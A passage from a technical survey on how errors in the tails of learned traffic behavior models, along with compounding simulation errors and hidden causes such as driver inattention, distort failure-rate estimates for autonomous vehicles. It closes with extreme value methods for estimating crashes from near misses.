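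Suppose drivers follow too closely 1% of the time and look away from the road 10% of the time, and the car ahead brakes hard in one of every thousand ten-second intervals. A model that gets all three frequencies right but treats the events as independent makes them coincide once in a million intervals. Real drivers may pay more attention when they are close behind another car. If they look away only a tenth as often then, the true figure is one in ten million, and the model makes the coincidence ten times too common. Alternatively, tailgaters may be the ones who look at their phones. If they look away three times as often as other drivers, the model makes the coincidence about three times too rare.

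The remedies for heavy tails do little about this. Pachebat's transformation acts on each variable separately and leaves the dependence between variables unchanged, so the network still has to learn it from the data. Hickling and Prangle also treat each variable separately. They tried letting the tail of one variable depend on the others, but found that version harder to train.

In April 2024, such a coincidence brought Dubai almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as in any 12 hours of the 1979–2020 record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the northward wind and the humidity were both high but within the range recorded there. Only their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new to the region.

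### Errors that accumulate in closed loop

The causes so far concern how well a model fits its data. A simulator also has to use the model step after step, and this creates an error that can make crashes too common. During ordinary training, the network receives the recorded situation at each step and predicts the next one. *Flow-ERD* (2026), which proposes a traffic model, writes the training loss as

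−E Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | Hₜ),

where Hₜ is the recorded history up to step t and sₜ₊₁ the recorded next state. In simulation, the history consists of the model's own earlier outputs. A simulated car that drifts a few centimeters to one side is now in a slightly unfamiliar position, so its next move is less accurate, and it may drift further. Researchers call this covariate shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) described the mechanism long before learned traffic models became common.

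A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a simulated driver makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never gets back on track. A mistake at step t spoils the remaining H − t steps of a run of length H, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

ε · H² / 2.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and ten steps per second, an 8-second run has about 0.3 spoiled steps on average, and an 80-second run has about 32, a hundred times as many. If drivers always recovered within a second, a run ten times as long would have only ten times as many spoiled steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that quadratic growth with run length is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can ask the expert what to do.

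Roads are rarely the worst case, since a driver who has drifted can usually steer back, but whether a simulated driver does so depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues started a simulated car in an abnormal state, CAT-K let it drift into the oncoming lane, while their add-on CRAFT brought it back to the center of its own lane. CAT-K also made bad errors in sharp turns, leaving the road or driving the wrong way, because the pieces of motion needed for such turns are rare in its vocabulary. In this case, having too little rare behavior in the model caused too many failures in simulation.

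The amount of drift varies greatly between simulators. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) suggests that compounding errors may explain why TrafficBots, a learned simulator, had a very high collision rate in long runs. SMART, also learned, collided about as rarely as the rule-based SUMO. Training in closed loop often helps, though *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that some of the gains credited to it may have other causes, such as a different training loss.

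Replayed traffic is the extreme case, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *AETHER* (2026) compared replay with reactive traffic for four driving systems in 656 matched pairs of runs. Under replay, 200 collisions with other vehicles were not the tested car's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of the 200, so its own abrupt braking cannot explain them. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell by 0.28 per run (95% interval 0.20 to 0.38), while collisions that were its fault rose by 0.04, which is within the margin of error. Nearly all the rear-end collisions under replay thus happened because the cars behind could not brake in response to the tested car.

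A remedy for these artifacts can introduce the opposite error. *Flow-ERD* describes training the model to minimize the reverse KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[ q(x) / p(x) ],

which takes the average over simulated behavior instead of recorded behavior. It heavily penalizes a simulated trajectory that real traffic almost never produces, so it discourages drifting. But it barely penalizes omissions. If a model leaves out a dangerous behavior with a real probability of 10⁻⁶ and is otherwise perfect, its reverse KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁶, whereas the ordinary KL divergence is infinite. A developer who removes spurious crashes in this way may therefore remove some of the real ones too.

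### Causes that recordings leave out

A trajectory log shows where a driver went, but it doesn't show whether the driver was looking at the road. Let s be the recorded situation, a the driver's action and c a hidden cause, such as attention. Then

p(a | s) = Σ p(c | s) · p(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over the possible values of c. A model trained only on situations and actions learns the left-hand side, an average over attentive and inattentive drivers. At any single step, this average can be exactly right.

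Inattention lasts for many time steps, so a model that draws the driver's action independently at each step almost never produces long lapses, which are the dangerous ones. Suppose drivers look away for two seconds at a time, once every 20 seconds. When the car ahead brakes, there is a 1 in 40 chance that the driver behind looked away within the last half second and will not react for at least another 1.5 seconds, which is 15 steps at ten steps per second. The model has the right share of inattentive steps, 10%, but it gives 15 of them in a row a probability of 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵.

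A network that uses past motion can do better, because a driver who should have braked a second ago and did not is probably still looking elsewhere. But it can learn this only from recordings of drivers failing to react when they needed to, and those recordings are rare.

Models can also produce strange behavior too often when its causes are missing from the data. When CAT-K stopped a car on an empty road, it was probably reproducing a reaction to an obstacle that the sensors had missed. Such a stop can cause rear-end collisions with no obstacle there to explain them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists causal confusion, in which a model learns something that accompanies the cause instead of the cause itself, as one reason imitation-trained traffic behaves unrealistically.

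Information about where drivers were looking has to come from sources such as cameras inside cars or crash investigations, because more trajectories of the same kind will not reveal it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which models how drivers respond to a threat, cites one study that fitted a model to drivers' braking before real crashes and near-crashes, with and without glances away from the road. A developer can add a hidden attention variable to a behavior model and use such studies to set how often attention lapses and for how long.

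### Rules that prevent crashes

Hand-written driver models have a simpler fault, which is that their designers built them to avoid collisions. The classic rules of Gipps and Krauß have the follower choose a speed from which it could still stop if the leader braked. In a basic version, with gap d, follower speed v_F, leader speed v_L, reaction time τ and braking rate b for both cars, the condition is

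v_F · τ + v_F² / 2b ≤ d + v_L² / 2b.

The left-hand side is the distance the follower needs to stop, and the right-hand side is the distance available. With a leader at 20 m/s, a gap of 20 m, τ = 1 s and b = 5 m/s², the follower can drive at up to 20 m/s. If the gap shrinks to 10 m, it has to slow to 17.9 m/s.

A follower that obeys this rule cannot hit a leader that brakes no harder than b. The probability of a rear-end collision through inattention is then zero, and r is also zero for every failure that requires such a collision.

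*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found that several learned highway drivers crashed and left the road far more often than the rule-based ones, and for that reason calls the learned drivers poor models of human behavior. Real drivers do crash much less than those networks did. But the rule-based drivers' low crash rate isn't evidence that they are realistic, because it follows from the formula regardless of how real drivers behave. A developer can lengthen τ at random to imitate a distracted driver, but the formula doesn't specify how often to do so.

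### A weather model trained without strong storms

Agents can also fail because of their surroundings, such as weather. Researchers can test learned models of the atmosphere in a way that nobody has tested models of traffic at the same scale. They remove the most extreme events from decades of data, train a model on the rest, and check whether it still predicts the extremes. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record.

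The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Its training data were snapshots from 1979 to 2015. The team measured a tropical cyclone's strength by its air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. A pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, and below 970 hPa to Category 5. The team prepared five training sets, trained five networks on each from different random starting weights, and tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

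| Training set | Snapshots withheld | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Strengthened, though somewhat too little |
| Random | 25%, none with a strong tropical storm | As good as with the full set |
| No strong storms | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (25%) | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Those with such pressure in that basin | Strengthened in that basin, many to well below 970 hPa |
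| None in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressure in that basin | Strengthened in that basin, many to well below 970 hPa |

The random set rules out having less data as the explanation. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Almost all 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full set reached Category 5, while all the forecasts from networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first. Those networks also predicted that a storm that was already strong at the start would weaken toward the intensities in their training data. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

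Average scores did not reveal this. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather and on weaker storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, since the winds that steer a storm are not rare.

The reduced training set still contained examples of low pressure, because Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues had left in storms from outside the tropics, which often have a pressure below 988 hPa. But low pressure is much more loosely linked to strong wind in those storms than in tropical cyclones. The team concludes that the networks could not use these examples because the storms work differently. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help, since they have the same mechanism. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on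 everything.

The Dubai rain fits this pattern. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the highest value for the area in their training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute these forecasts to similar, equally heavy rainstorms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere in the training data, and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from lighter rain.

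FourCastNet is an older model, but newer models show a similar limit in larger samples of events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi underestimated both the number of records and their intensity. The further a record exceeded the old one, the larger the error, as if each forecast had a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. A conventional model based on physical equations had much less of this bias.

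These three models predict a single outcome and tend to average out extremes, so models that generate a whole distribution might do better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested such models on tropical cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted storm location better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. After errors in each variable were corrected separately, FGN also reproduced how wind and pressure vary together, even though its training had scored each variable on its own. This is encouraging for models of coinciding lapses. But FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, more than the physics-based system did.

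Adding records of rare events to the training data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a database of past tropical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those the leading operational models made at least a day later. The evaluation did not withhold strong storms from training, so it doesn't show whether the model can predict a storm stronger than any on record. The nearest equivalent for traffic would be a large set of recorded crashes. If the same holds for drivers, crashes from other cities would be useful as long as they had the same causes, but hard braking by attentive drivers would reveal little about drivers who never brake.

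## How an error in the tail changes the estimated failure rate

A tail error matters to a tester because it changes the failure rate computed in simulation. The size of the change depends on the agent as well as the model, so the same faulty traffic model can produce a nearly correct failure rate for one car and a rate hundreds of times too low for another.

### The ratio as an average over real failures

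Let p(x) be the real probability of a trajectory x, q(x) its probability under the behavior model, and F the set of trajectories in which the agent fails. Assume for now that every failure the simulator can produce could also happen on the road. Then multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

q(F) = Σ q(x) = Σ p(x) · [ q(x) / p(x) ],

where both sums run over the failures in F. Dividing by the true failure rate p(F) gives the ratio r:

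r = q(F) / p(F) = Σ [ p(x) / p(F) ] · [ q(x) / p(x) ].

The first bracket is the share of real failures that happen in the way x describes, so r is the average of q/p over the failures the agent would really have. The formula does not include ordinary driving, so a model can fit ordinary driving almost perfectly and still have any value of r.

Because r is an average, it can be close to 1 even when the model gets the frequency of each kind of crash badly wrong. Suppose the model makes one kind of crash, which accounts for 90% of a car's real crashes, half as common as it should be, and makes the other 10% six times as common as they should be. Then r = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.05. The estimated rate is only 5% too high, but an engineer who used the simulation to decide which crashes to prevent first would choose the wrong ones.

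If the simulator also produces failures that cannot happen in reality, these add their total probability divided by p(F) to r. Because p(F) is tiny, this term can easily dominate. For a car that fails once in a million real trips, a simulation artifact that causes one crash in 100,000 simulated trips adds 10 to r.

### An example with two normal distributions

In the simplest case, a single number x measures how badly the surrounding traffic behaves on a trip, and an agent fails when x exceeds the most it can handle. On 99% of real trips, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the other 1%, perhaps because a driver nearby is distracted, the standard deviation is 3. The behavior model is a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real mixture. That variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, so the model's standard deviation is 1.04.

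| Agent fails when x exceeds | Real failures per million trips | Failures per million under the model | Real rate divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,800 | 168,000 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2,923 | 1,946 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 943 | 59 | 16 |
| 5 | 478 | 0.75 | 640 |
| 6 | 228 | 0.0039 | 59,000 |

For a poor agent that fails whenever x exceeds 1, the model overestimates the failure rate by about 4%. The error grows quickly as the agent gets safer, because the 1% of trips that are unusual make up a larger share of the real failures. They account for about half of the failures when the threshold is 3 and 99.9% when it is 5, but the model represents these trips only by slightly widening its single curve.

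If a developer improves the agent so that it fails beyond 5 instead of beyond 3, its real failure rate falls by a factor of six, but its simulated rate falls by a factor of 2,600. The relative gap between the two rates is widest for the safest agents, whose rates are also the hardest to check on the road.

A model with too heavy a tail overstates the failure rate. If real disturbances were normally distributed and the model used a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the estimated failure rate would be about 5 times the true rate at a limit of 3 standard deviations and about 1,500 times the true rate at a limit of 5.

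With only one variable, a tester could discover the problem by counting. Among 10,000 recorded trips, about nine would have a value above 4, while the model predicts fewer than one. But a traffic scene has hundreds of variables, and testers may not have thought to count the combination that makes a particular agent fail.

### More simulation converges on the model's rate

Testers use faster methods than plain Monte Carlo to estimate small probabilities, but these methods estimate q(F), so none of them corrects a tail error. Importance sampling draws trajectories from another distribution g, the proposal, under which failures are common. It corrects for this by giving each simulated failure the weight q(x)/g(x). The average over N draws is

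(1/N) Σ [ q(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ) ] · 1{xᵢ is a failure},

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the sum of g(x) · q(x)/g(x) over all failures, in which g cancels and leaves q(F). As Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state, the estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure that is possible under the nominal model. In the example, moving the model's curve so that it centers on 5 makes half of all draws failures. About 550 draws then give the rate of 0.75 per million to within 10%, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about 130 million. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) reports a comparable gain for traffic, with importance sampling 7,000 times faster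 than plain Monte Carlo for crashes caused by cars cutting in.

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures in stages. The tester chooses a series of shrinking gaps between the car and other traffic, ending at zero, and runs simulations until some reach the first gap. The simulator copies those runs at that moment, continues each copy with new random behavior until some reach the second gap, and repeats this for each remaining gap. The estimated failure rate is the product of the fractions of runs that succeed at each stage. With six stages and a success rate of 10% at each, the product is one in a million. If the runs within a stage are nearly independent, about 32,000 partial runs give a relative error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million complete runs for the same error. But the behavior model generates the traffic at every stage, so each fraction converges to a conditional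 probability under q, and the product converges to q(F).

More computation therefore narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. For the agent that fails beyond 5, a hundred million plain simulations would typically give a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.92 failures per million trips. Ten billion would narrow it to about 0.73 to 0.77, while the true rate is 478 per million. A test of only 10,000 simulated trips would almost certainly contain no failures, and the rule of three would then put the rate below 300 per million with 95% confidence. That bound is correct for the simulated traffic but lower than the real rate.

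A confidence interval from simulation covers only the randomness of the simulation. The uncertainty in the model's parameters can be much larger. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) computes accident probabilities from a model in which a car moves at random between states such as fast driving and braking for a hazard, at rates fitted to recorded traffic. The rate at which a car driving fast through an intersection starts to brake there is estimated from two observations, at 1,800 per hour. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, as the paper assumes, a 95% interval for this rate runs from about 220 to 5,000 per hour. Narrowing this interval requires more recordings, because further runs of the accident model add no information about the rate.

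Importance weights let a tester check how much the estimated failure rate depends on the nominal model q. After simulating a set of failures, the tester can multiply each weight by q′(x)/q(x), where q′ is a second plausible behavior model, to estimate the failure rate under q′ without running the agent again. If two models fit the recordings equally well but give rates a hundredfold apart, the recordings do not determine the failure rate. The calculation works only if the original proposal covered the failures that matter under q′. Even when two models agree, they may share an error.

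### One extreme event or many moderate ones

In the example, a single extreme disturbance causes each failure. Other failures build up from many moderate disturbances, and the two kinds are sensitive to different errors. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied this for the probability that a sum of independent random quantities exceeds a high level. They set the true probability near 10⁻⁵, removed the top 0.1% of each quantity's distribution, and recomputed the probability. When the quantities had heavy tails, from t-distributions with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom, this removed nearly all of the probability. It removed much less when the quantities were normally distributed.

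Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how a large sum arises. With heavy tails, it usually comes from one enormous term, the kind the cut removes. With light tails, it usually comes from every term being somewhat larger than average, and the data contain many values of that size.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the true distributions with finite samples, like the recordings a developer would have. For sums of ten terms and a probability near 10⁻⁵, light-tailed quantities gave rough but usable estimates from 1,000 observations. With 100,000, most estimates were within 50% of the true value. Heavy-tailed quantities needed a million observations to do as well as light-tailed ones did with 1,000. In the heavy-tailed cases, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, vastly understated the uncertainty because resampling cannot produce a value larger than any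 in the data. For such cases, they recommend collecting far more than 1/p observations, where p is the probability to be estimated.

Speeds and braking have physical limits, so the theorems do not transfer directly to traffic. But running a red light at full speed resembles the single enormous term, because one rare act is enough to cause a crash. A crash that develops slowly between lanes, as several drivers each leave a little less room than usual, is more like the light-tailed sum. There, missing extremes matter little, but small errors in common behavior add up. For example, if a crash requires the sum of ten normally distributed disturbances to exceed a threshold, and the true probability of this is 10⁻⁵, a model whose standard deviation is 5% too low underestimates that probability by a factor of 2.8.

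### Errors that multiply over time

A trajectory consists of many steps, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything that came before. The ratio between model and reality is therefore also a product:

q(x) / p(x) = Π [ q(xₜ | earlier steps) / p(xₜ | earlier steps) ].

If the simulator correctly reproduces the agent's own decisions and the physics of the cars, the terms for both are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The importance weights used by Delecki and colleagues simplify to a product over steps for the same reason.

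Some crashes happen only if another driver keeps drifting toward the tested car for two seconds, or 20 steps at ten steps per second. If the model makes this movement 20% too rare at every step, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8²⁰ = 0.0115 times the real value, or about 87 times too low. If the movement is 5% too rare at every step, the probability is 2.8 times too low. If the movement is 20% too common, the sequence becomes 38 times too common.

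The product grows like this only when the errors at successive steps are in the same direction. If the movement is alternately 20% too rare and 20% too common, the sequence is only 1.5 times too rare. A failure that needs the movement at any one of the 20 steps, instead of all of them, is understated by only about 20%. Sustained lapses are the worst case, and a model that ignores a driver's attention tends to omit them.

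Testers sometimes have to choose the probabilities for each step themselves. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulated a left turn onto a busy road, where the other cars could depart at random from their usual driving rule. Because they lacked data, they set the probability of a moderate change in acceleration to 1% per step of 0.18 seconds and that of a large change to 0.1%. Rough values were good enough for their aim of finding many likely failures, but it would be risky to base a failure rate on them. If a collision needs five large changes in a row, that sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under the model, and doubling the per-step probability makes it 32 times as likely.

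### When two agents change places

Developers often want to know only whether a new version of the software is safer than the old one. It is tempting to assume that errors in the traffic model affect both versions equally and cancel. But for agents A and B,

(estimated rate of A) / (estimated rate of B) = (r_A / r_B) · (true rate of A) / (true rate of B),

and the errors cancel only if r_A and r_B are equal. Each is an average over a different set of failures, so there is no general reason why they should be.

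In the earlier example, one car brakes late when the driver ahead stops hard, and another stops abruptly in front of distracted drivers. On real roads, the first crashes twice per million trips and the second eight times. The traffic model has the right frequency of hard stops but makes distracted drivers 20 times too rare. In simulation, the late braker still crashes twice per million trips, but the abrupt stopper crashes only 0.4 times. The abrupt stopper therefore appears to crash one fifth as often as the late braker, when it actually crashes four times as often. A developer who chose software by this test would select for abrupt stopping, because the simulation leaves out most of the crashes it causes.

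If agent A fails only in situations where agent B also fails, then q(F) cannot be larger for A than for B under any behavior model, so the simulation never ranks them in the wrong order. In the example with two normal distributions, the simulation correctly ranks the agent that fails beyond 5 above the one that fails beyond 3, although the size of the improvement is wrong by a factor of more than 400. A tester can look for exceptions to this condition by running the old and new versions of an agent against the same random traffic and searching for trips in which only the new version crashes. The traffic model limits this search too, because a simulator without distracted drivers cannot reveal a new weakness to them.

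A large enough difference between the two estimates also shows which true failure rate is higher. If the tester has reason to believe that both estimates are within a factor of k of the truth, they can take r_A/r_B to be at most k². With k = 10, the estimates must differ by more than a factor of 100 to guarantee the right order, and few software updates change the failure rate that much.

Some comparisons hardly depend on the behavior model. Bärgman, Åkerberg Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, reconstructed 34 real rear-end crashes and used several driver models to simulate how many a safety system would have prevented. The estimated benefit of automatic emergency braking barely changed between driver models, because the braking works whether or not the driver reacts. The estimated benefit of a collision warning, which prevents a crash only if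 the driver reacts to it, differed greatly between models built on different principles. The simulations start from real crashes, so the results don't show how often such crashes occur.

### Experiments that changed the traffic and kept the car

Two studies kept the driving software fixed and changed the traffic model in nuPlan, a simulator and dataset built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Traffic in nuPlan usually follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, warns that this may unfairly favor driving software that is also built on IDM.

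Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, ran one program, Diffusion Planner, against five kinds of traffic in difficult scenes, for eight seconds at a time. Its collision rate was 1.53% with replayed traffic, 2.33% with IDM traffic and 1.45% with the team's own diffusion model. With an older diffusion model that did not react to the car, the rate was 8.92%, about six times the rate with the team's model. The hard set has about 280 scenes, so if these rates are shares of scenes, 1.45% is about four collisions, and chance could easily explain the smaller differences but is unlikely to explain the sixfold one.

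Most of the other results are scores from 0 to 100, which combine progress, comfort and TTC and drop to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced the IDM traffic with SMART, the learned model described earlier. Both teams tested some of the same driving software on the same set of hard scenes:

| Driving software | Peng: IDM traffic | Peng: diffusion traffic | Hagedorn: IDM traffic | Hagedorn: SMART traffic |
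|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76.1 | 67.4 | 76 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |

The two teams got nearly the same scores with IDM traffic. When they used learned traffic instead, Diffusion Planner's score rose seven points in one study and fell five in the other. PlanTF overtook PDM-Closed by six points in the diffusion traffic but remained 16 points behind it in SMART traffic. Each team has evidence that its traffic is more realistic than IDM, so knowing that traffic is more realistic on average is evidently not enough to determine which software is better.

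The ranking of planners also changes within the study by Hagedorn and colleagues. GameFormer, which combines learning with rules, scored 70 to Diffusion Planner's 68 in IDM traffic, but 62 to Diffusion Planner's 63 in SMART traffic.

The two learned traffic models differ in how closely they follow the recordings. Peng and colleagues let their network drive only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, while the rest replay their recorded paths. This probably favors software that drives like the recorded person. On the hard scenes, the recorded human path's score rose from 69 to 86 points in their traffic but fell to 64 in SMART traffic.

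Part of the change may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some of nuPlan's rules in effect measure agreement with the recorded human, which penalizes software that drives well but differently, even in IDM traffic. When the traffic reacts more, the human's path is harder to follow, so software loses more points under such rules. This explanation fits the losses of the rule-based software in the diffusion traffic better than it fits the results with SMART, where imitation-trained software lost the most on ordinary scenes.

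Neither study measures the effect of the tail. Hagedorn and colleagues made their runs repeatable by always having SMART take its most probable action, so their traffic contained none of the model's unlikely behavior. The changes in rank came only from differences in typical driving.

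## Estimating crashes from near misses with extreme value theory

The failure rates discussed so far come from crashes in simulated traffic, so they depend on the behavior model that produces the crashes. Extreme value theory (EVT) can estimate failure rates from near misses, without any crashes.

In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko developed this method for right-angle crashes at traffic lights. They published it as a journal article in 2006. They measured the post-encroachment time (PET) between crossing cars and defined a crash as a PET of zero or less. If short PETs become rarer smoothly as they approach zero, a curve fitted to them also gives the probability of a crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko used crash records only to check the result.

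Before this, engineers usually counted conflicts and multiplied by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* (Farah and Azevedo, 2017) cites a ratio of one crash to thousands of conflicts, depending on what counts as a conflict. Engineers have to estimate such a ratio from crash records, and using it assumes that conflicts are equally dangerous everywhere. EVT can give different crash estimates for two intersections with a hundred near misses each if the near misses at one come much closer to contact.

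### Block maxima

Analysts first multiply every measurement by −1, so that the most dangerous encounters have the largest values. A time-to-collision (TTC) of 0.4 seconds becomes −0.4, and a crash has a value of zero. They then divide the observation period into blocks, such as 15 minutes each, and keep only the largest value in each block.

Suppose a block contains n independent encounters, each with probability F(z) of staying below z. The largest of them stays below z with probability F(z)ⁿ. Nobody knows F well enough in its tail to use this formula directly. A theorem of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko gets around the problem. If the maximum, after suitable shifting and rescaling, settles down to some fixed distribution as n grows, and that distribution is not a single point, then it must have the form

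G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

wherever the square bracket is positive. This is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages: the shape of F hardly matters, apart from a few numbers that the analyst can estimate.

The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the distance and never reaches zero. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}, whose tail falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at μ − σ/ξ, beyond which the probability is zero.

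The probability of a crash in one block is the part of the distribution beyond contact:

R = 1 − G(0).

Farah and Azevedo applied this to overtaking. They had 100 people pass slower cars in a driving simulator and treated each maneuver as a block. For the fit they kept the 463 crash-free maneuvers in which the TTC to the oncoming car was below 1.5 seconds when the driver finished passing. The fitted values were μ = −0.993, σ = 0.383 and ξ = −0.236, which gives

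R = 1 − exp{ −[1 − 0.236 × 0.993/0.383]^(1/0.236) } ≈ 0.018.

By this estimate, about 1.8% of such close passes would end in a head-on collision.

### Peaks over threshold

The block maxima method wastes data because it keeps only the worst event in each block. If two serious near misses happen in the same quarter-hour, the analyst discards the less serious one, while an uneventful quarter-hour still contributes a value. Songchitruksa and Tarko reduced the waste by keeping up to three values per block. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every exceedance, or observation beyond a chosen threshold u.

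A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan gives the distribution of the excess y, the amount by which an exceedance passes the threshold. Whenever the theorem for maxima holds and u is high enough, the probability that the excess is at most y is approximately

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. It has the same shape ξ as the GEV distribution for the same data, and its scale is σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ). For ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − exp(−y/σ_u). For negative ξ the tail ends at u − σ_u/ξ, the same end point as in the GEV distribution.

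Researchers disagree about whether block maxima or peaks over threshold works better. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compared the two on PETs from 4,189 lane changes, and Farah and Azevedo report that peaks over threshold did better. In Farah and Azevedo's own data on overtaking, block maxima gave more stable fits. They conclude that peaks over threshold often uses data more efficiently, but that block maxima may be preferable when the observations are not quite independent or do not all follow the same distribution.

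### What the theorems assume

Both theorems, in their basic form, assume independent observations. Trajectory data are far from independent, because at ten measurements per second, one dangerous encounter produces dozens of small TTC values. Keeping only the smallest TTC of each encounter removes most of this dependence. Some dependence remains between encounters. Songchitruksa and Tarko found that one short PET was often followed by others.

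Block maxima can still be used with such clustering as long as it fades with time. The limiting distribution is then G^θ instead of G, where θ is roughly one divided by the average number of extremes in a cluster. Because G^θ is another GEV distribution with the same shape, the fit needs no separate correction for clustering. With a threshold, the analyst has to decide which exceedances belong together and keep the largest of each cluster. Songchitruksa and Tarko chose block maxima mainly to avoid this judgment.

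The theorems also assume that the distribution stays the same over time, but traffic changes from hour to hour. At one of the Indiana intersections, PETs became noticeably longer late in the afternoon even though traffic was growing. Weather records showed rain, and Songchitruksa and Tarko suspect that drivers had become more careful. An estimate based mostly on such hours would not represent the whole year.

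The formulas are exact only in the limit of very long blocks or very high thresholds. Short blocks or low thresholds bias the estimate because ordinary driving influences the fitted tail, but long blocks or high thresholds leave few observations. Songchitruksa and Tarko simulated PETs with a known crash rate and found that quarter-hour blocks, with about six PETs each, gave crash estimates that were too low even after hundreds of days. Half-hour blocks, with about twelve PETs each, removed the bias. Songchitruksa and Tarko recommend an average of at least ten PETs per block.

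Even if all these conditions hold, the extrapolation requires crashes to lie on the same smooth curve as near misses. That depends on how crashes happen, and neither theorem guarantees it.

### From trajectories to crashes per year

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used peaks over threshold on simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds. The procedure is the same for recorded traffic:

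1. Compute the TTC of each pair of vehicles at every time step. Since paths at intersections cross and curve, Liu and colleagues take the shortest distance between the outlines of the two vehicles along their direction of relative motion, and divide it by their relative speed.
2. Keep the smallest TTC of each encounter and multiply it by −1.
3. Choose a threshold u.
4. Fit σ and ξ to the exceedances by maximum likelihood, and check the fitted curve against the data.
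5. Evaluate the fitted tail at zero. The probability that an exceedance is a crash is R = [1 + ξ(0 − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ), or zero if the bracket is negative.
6. Multiply by the number of exceedances, n_u, and scale up from the observation time t to a year, T:

N = n_u × R × T/t.

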